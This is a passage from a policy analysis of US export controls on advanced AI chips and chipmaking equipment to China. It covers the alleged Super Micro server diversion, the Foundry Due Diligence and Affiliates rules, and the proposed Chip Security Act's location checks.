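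Nvidia has its reputation to protect. Industry and government officials told Allen in 2024 that it had taken steps to make smuggling less likely. Prosecutors have since subpoenaed it in investigations of diverted Super Micro servers and of Megaspeed, which signed $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that prosecutors were treating Nvidia as a witness, not the focus. Nvidia said it cooperates with all government requests for information. On 30 November it had announced a new compliance officer who would report to its chief executive and board, according to EconoTimes.

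### Nvidia's sales in Singapore

Allen also looked for signs of smuggling in Nvidia's accounts. In December 2024 he noted that the company's quarterly revenue from Singapore had grown from under $1 billion in late 2022 to close to $8 billion by the third quarter of 2024. He doubted Singapore had enough spare electricity to run all those chips, and suggested this could be evidence of smuggling.

His March 2025 report contains figures that undermine this inference. Singapore was the billing location for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its latest fiscal year, but the shipping location for only 2 percent. A multinational company can pay through its Singapore office for servers that go straight to a data centre elsewhere, so most of the chips billed to Singapore never needed electricity there. The shipping figure doesn't rule out smuggling, because it reflects where the chips were first delivered,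 not where they ended up. Singapore had recently arrested three people accused of helping to smuggle AI chips to China. To find diversion, investigators need records of individual orders and deliveries rather than national revenue totals.

### The Super Micro case

The server maker Super Micro checked its customer's warehouses, but smugglers deceived it with fake servers, according to US prosecutors. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations against co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The announcement refers to Super Micro only as "the U.S. Manufacturer".

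Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025, as BIS was publishing its guidance on diversion.

The defendants allegedly gave Super Micro's compliance team false documents and set up thousands of non-working replica servers for it to inspect. The team counted 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025, EconoTimes reports. Some of the replicas reappeared at a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Switching on a random sample of the servers would have been a better test than counting them and reading their labels.

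Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). He is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over illegal server exports, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

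The US indictment charges neither Super Micro nor Nvidia. KEYT reports that Super Micro ended its contract with Sun, cut ties with the other two defendants, and told reporters that it has a "robust compliance program" and is cooperating with investigators. Prosecutors portray its compliance team as a victim of the scheme. But Liaw was a senior vice president and board member, and BIS's guidance allows the agency to attribute an employee's knowledge to the company. If the allegations against Liaw are true, BIS could argue that Super Micro "knew" about the diversion even though its auditors were deceived.

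## Rules that change who has to know the end user

Super Micro's auditors counted servers in a warehouse because US rules let the company ship to Southeast Asia without a licence and relied on it to notice a false buyer. A different rule could have given the job of spotting false buyers to a licensing officer or a chip factory, or replaced it with an electronic check. BIS and Congress have tried or proposed several such rules.

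### Bans that cover a whole country

In December 2024 BIS applied both kinds of control to high-bandwidth memory, as Allen described that month for CSIS. It put the advanced versions under a country-wide ban. A seller needs a licence to export memory to China if its bandwidth divided by its area is above 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and BIS presumes it will refuse the licence. BIS still allowed sales of an older version, HBM2, but only directly to the user, and only if the user would not run AI on it or build AI chips with it. A seller can tell from a data sheet whether the ban applies, but before selling HBM2 it has to find out how the customer will use it.

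A ban is easy to check, but sellers lose harmless orders along with dangerous ones. It also requires officials to know the product well enough to set the right threshold, and in 2022 they did not. Government sources told Allen for his 2025 CSIS report that officials had expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip that stayed under one of the two limits. But Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips to switch off defective parts after manufacture, and it made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s.

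Country-wide bans do not end diversion through third countries. The memory ban also covers Chinese-owned companies abroad, so Huawei can't legally buy advanced memory through a subsidiary in Vietnam, but a seller there still has to find out who owns its customer. The November 2026 licence requirement has officials do part of that checking for AI chips in five countries, but smugglers can set up a buyer in another country.

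### Equipment bought for older chips

Because many chipmaking machines can make both old and advanced chips, BIS bans only the most specialised tools country-wide and restricts the rest by end use and end user. In December 2024 it loosened the end-use and end-user restrictions for some factories through a licence exception called Restricted Fabrication Facility. An eligible Chinese factory could buy certain less specialised tools without a licence even though it was on the Entity List. The seller still could not supply equipment that it knew was for advanced chips.

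One eligible factory was XMC, a subsidiary of the memory maker YMTC and reportedly Huawei's main partner for making high-bandwidth memory. BIS wrote that XMC posed a "significant risk" of becoming involved in advanced chips. Industry sources told Allen that YMTC's network had already used XMC to get around YMTC's listing. He saw little to stop XMC from buying tools for older chips and later using them to make high-bandwidth memory. He also expected other factories to ask for the same treatment until someone proved they were making advanced chips, by which time the tools would be in China.

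Allen acknowledged that the exception was still stricter than what came before, since XMC had not been on the Entity List. But events soon supported his concern. Industry sources told him for the 2025 report that two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American equipment after promising to use it only for older chips and denying any link to Huawei. Officials said that suppliers could often make such sales without a licence, so the buyers did not need the exception. Some of the machines sat unused. The sources said that in late 2024 and early 2025 Huawei arranged for equipment from both companies, and from its own factory in Dongguan, to go to SMIC's most advanced plant.

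SMIC then expected to raise its output of 7-nanometre wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips, from about 20,000 a month to 50,000 by the end of 2025. The account rests on anonymous sources, but if it is right, the suppliers could have checked their customers' factories on the day of delivery and found nothing wrong, because the machines were moved later.

### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

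Huawei also used shell companies to order finished silicon from TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, after the United States cut Huawei off from it in 2020. Government officials told Allen that TSMC made more than 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip this way.

Huawei's newer Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, so 2 million dies could make 1 million chips. About a quarter fail during packaging, the step that joins the dies to their memory, which leaves roughly 750,000 working chips. Allen's sources said SMIC was getting only about 16 fully working dies from each wafer. At that rate, SMIC would have needed 125,000 wafers to match TSMC's deliveries, or more than six months of its entire 7-nanometre output.

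TSMC had depended on its customers to tell it what their chips could do. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 reduced that dependence in several steps:

1. The foundry must presume that any logic chip made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or better is a restricted AI chip for data centres. Unless it can overcome the presumption, it needs a licence to export the chip.
2. It can rely on the designer's statement of the chip's performance if BIS has put the designer on its approved list, or if the designer has the temporary status of "authorised".
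3. For other designers, an approved packaging company, or the foundry if it does the packaging itself, can attest that the chip is below the limit. The ceiling is about 30 to 40 billion transistors, depending on the date of export and whether the chip contains high-bandwidth memory.
4. The foundry must complete a "know your customer" form on its designers and report to BIS. The temporary arrangements ran until 13 April 2026, after which designers had to apply for approval.

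Under the presumption, a foundry that knows too little about its customer can't ship without a licence, whereas a control that depends on knowledge may let a seller that knows little go ahead with the sale. The transistor limit also helps, because a packager can estimate the number of transistors from the chip's size and manufacturing process without trusting the customer.

In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Harithas write that most of the burden falls on foundries, which have to collect the information, verify it and send it to BIS. Makers of harmless chips are affected too, since a 14-nanometre chip unrelated to AI can be held up if nobody trustworthy will vouch for it. Lin and Harithas cite reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders packaged in China even when the packaging company had BIS approval. They also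 doubted that BIS could handle all the information it was asking for.

They nevertheless judged that the new rules closed most of the loopholes. That judgment also relied on the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS issued the same week. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule and has now mostly rescinded it. The Foundry Rule covers orders for new chips but not a distributor's resale of a finished Nvidia server.

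Allen thought the rule would probably shut Huawei out of TSMC even if it used elaborate shell companies. He still worried that the money might tempt an approved designer to order chips for Huawei. BIS could remove such a firm from the approved list, but only after discovering what it had done. Allen wanted the government to tell TSMC clearly that the penalty for supplying Huawei again would far exceed the revenue, which would give the foundry a reason to keep watching even approved customers. He warned that Huawei might try the same tactics with Samsung or Intel.

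The rule remains in force, and BIS tightened it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that foundries and packagers now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Lee (2026) reports in *US Closes "Fast Track" for AI Chips Routed Through Southeast Asia*, a Korean-language article in the newspaper ETNews, that the change was meant to stop Chinese firms from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries. Approved packagers had offered a quick route for such orders. Lee also describes concern that the change will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies, which presumably have some legitimate customers.

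### The Affiliates Rule

For most of its history, the Entity List covered only the organisations it named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. The rule adds together the stakes of multiple listed owners and also applies to companies on BIS's list of military end users and to some parties under Treasury sanctions.

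If one listed company owns 30 percent of a buyer and another owns 25 percent, their combined 55 percent brings the buyer under the rule. Indirect ownership is harder to trace. Under the Treasury's sanctions test, on which BIS modelled its own, a holding company that is 60 percent owned by a listed company is itself restricted, and its stakes in other companies count in full. If the holding company owns half of the buyer, the buyer is covered, even though the listed company's indirect share is only 30 percent.

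A name search doesn't show who owns a customer, so an exporter would have to identify each customer's owners, then those owners' owners, and add up the stakes. BIS would no longer have to list every subsidiary, but thousands of exporters would have to research ownership separately, often in countries with poor company registers. Allen had praised the Entity List in 2024 as clear guidance for allied governments with few export-control staff, and an ownership test would make it less clear. A listed company could also avoid the rule by cutting its stake to 49 percent or putting the shares in someone else's name. SiEn and Pensun had denied any affiliation with Huawei, and the rule would have restricted either company only if listed companies owned at least half of it.

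The rule would change less for AI chips than for most other goods, because sellers of AI chips already have to check whether the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese, even if that parent isn't on a list. The main addition would be affiliates of listed companies based outside China, such as the companies in Southeast Asia that BIS listed in November 2026.

Exporters do not yet have to trace their customers' owners under the test, and the delay has had more to do with trade diplomacy than with how well the test would work. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 because of trade negotiations with China, according to Miller Chevalier. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues it through 10 January 2027, after which the rule will take effect unless BIS acts again. DIGITIMES's *US-China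 trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce.

### Location checks under the Chip Security Act

All of these rules are meant to identify the buyer before the sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks afterwards. The 2025 Senate version gave exporters 180 days to fit advanced chips with a way of verifying their location, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip had gone to another user, if someone had tampered with it, or if it was somewhere other than the place named in the licence.

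The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is looser. Its text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose an electronic mechanism or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option.

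The options differ greatly in strength. An attestation is only as reliable as the company that signs it. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a buyer could prepare for them, as the smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

An electronic check, or "ping", would be harder to fool. In a typical design, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times its reply, which contains a code that only that chip can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be no more than 500 kilometres away, far from mainland China. A smuggler can slow the reply down but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A replica server would fail because it has no real chip to produce the code.

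A smuggler could still disconnect the chip or try to extract its secret code. If the chip were disconnected, the seller would at least know that something might be wrong. Pings would not detect a Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, because those chips are where they should be. The November 2026 data-centre rule addresses this gap.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately they could carry out the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, Newsroom America reports. Foster wants the bill to pass, which is a reason to treat his account with some caution. Even if it is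 accurate, a company could build a tracking system without knowing how well it would withstand smugglers with physical access to the chips.

Lin and Harithas wrote in their CSIS assessment that exporters generally can't see whether a customer passes its chips on, and they asked how BIS could be sure that the stated recipient was the final one. Location checks are meant to solve this problem. Lin and Harithas were discussing the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas, not this bill, but the same uncertainty affects any sale to an intermediary.

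The act is not yet law. The House committee approved it by voice vote a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July it was one of three chip bills that senators planned to attach to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a slate of chip measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the three bills needed and that the final text was due within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance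 of becoming law if it stays in the bill. How much it changes will depend on whether the Commerce Department then chooses to rely on pings or on paperwork.

### Choosing targets or moving faster

In CSIS's *From Reaction to Strategy*, Harithas proposes a broader change. The government would approve trustworthy participants in advance instead of blacklisting suspicious ones. He compares BIS's current pursuit of smuggling networks to a game of "whack-a-mole". Under his proposal, certified sellers would form a trusted marketplace, digital shipping documents would be harder to forge, and only approved logistics firms could carry the goods. Those firms would have to tell BIS when a shipment did not arrive on time, so that officials could promptly make a spot check.

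This would catch a shipment that disappears on the way to an honest customer. It would be less effective against a customer that is part of the scheme, as Super Micro's customer allegedly was, because that customer would confirm delivery and then send the goods on.

Harithas also wants BIS to concentrate on goods it can realistically control. By his figures, one freight box can hold 609 leading AI chips, worth more than $24 million at about $40,000 each. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, sold only 53 of them in 2023, and moving one takes 13 truck-sized containers. The machines also need continuing support from ASML. Harithas therefore sees chip controls as a temporary way to raise China's costs, and would put more effort into controlling the equipment, spare parts and design software that China needs to make its own chips.

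Allen ended his December 2024 CSIS report by calling for "speedy, simple, and frequently updated" controls, which he thought would usually work better than a sophisticated policy that comes too late. The United States had made about one major update a year, while Chinese companies placed large orders as soon as they expected a restriction. The memory maker CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for high-bandwidth memory in February 2024, shortly after American commentators had suggested controlling it. Allen argued that taking more time to consult is also a policy choice, with its own downsides.

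Simple rules would also help exporters. Allen noted that the December 2024 package ran to more than 200 pages. Miller Chevalier reports that when BIS penalised Bosch in 2026, it found that the company's small US export-control team had lacked the expertise and resources to deal with a complicated rule from 2020. But the Bosch case also counts against frequent updates, since the team struggled with a rule that was new. Even Allen accepts some complexity, as he welcomed the Foundry Rule, which relies on elaborate lists, attestations and transistor counts.

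Allen and Harithas both think that BIS is too small to chase every smuggler, and that export controls can slow China but not stop it. Both want to keep chipmaking equipment from Chinese factories, but they disagree about chips. In his 2025 CSIS report, Allen wrote that the controls' success depends on preventing large-scale chip smuggling and on stopping Huawei and SMIC from producing a good substitute. Harithas treats chip leaks as largely unavoidable. His ranking of equipment above chips makes sense for a regulator with a fixed budget, but China can train AI on smuggled chips now, while factories take years to build.

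They also differ on how long to wait for allies. Harithas wants Washington to negotiate controls that its partners can accept, even if those controls are weaker than its own. Allen values allied controls too, particularly on lithography machines, but negotiation takes months, and he has documented what Chinese companies buy in the meantime. The United States could act first on goods that only American companies supply, such as Nvidia's chips, with less risk of losing sales to foreign competitors. For equipment that Japanese or Dutch firms also make, a fast American rule may shift orders to those firms unless their governments agree or Washington can enforce its own rules abroad.
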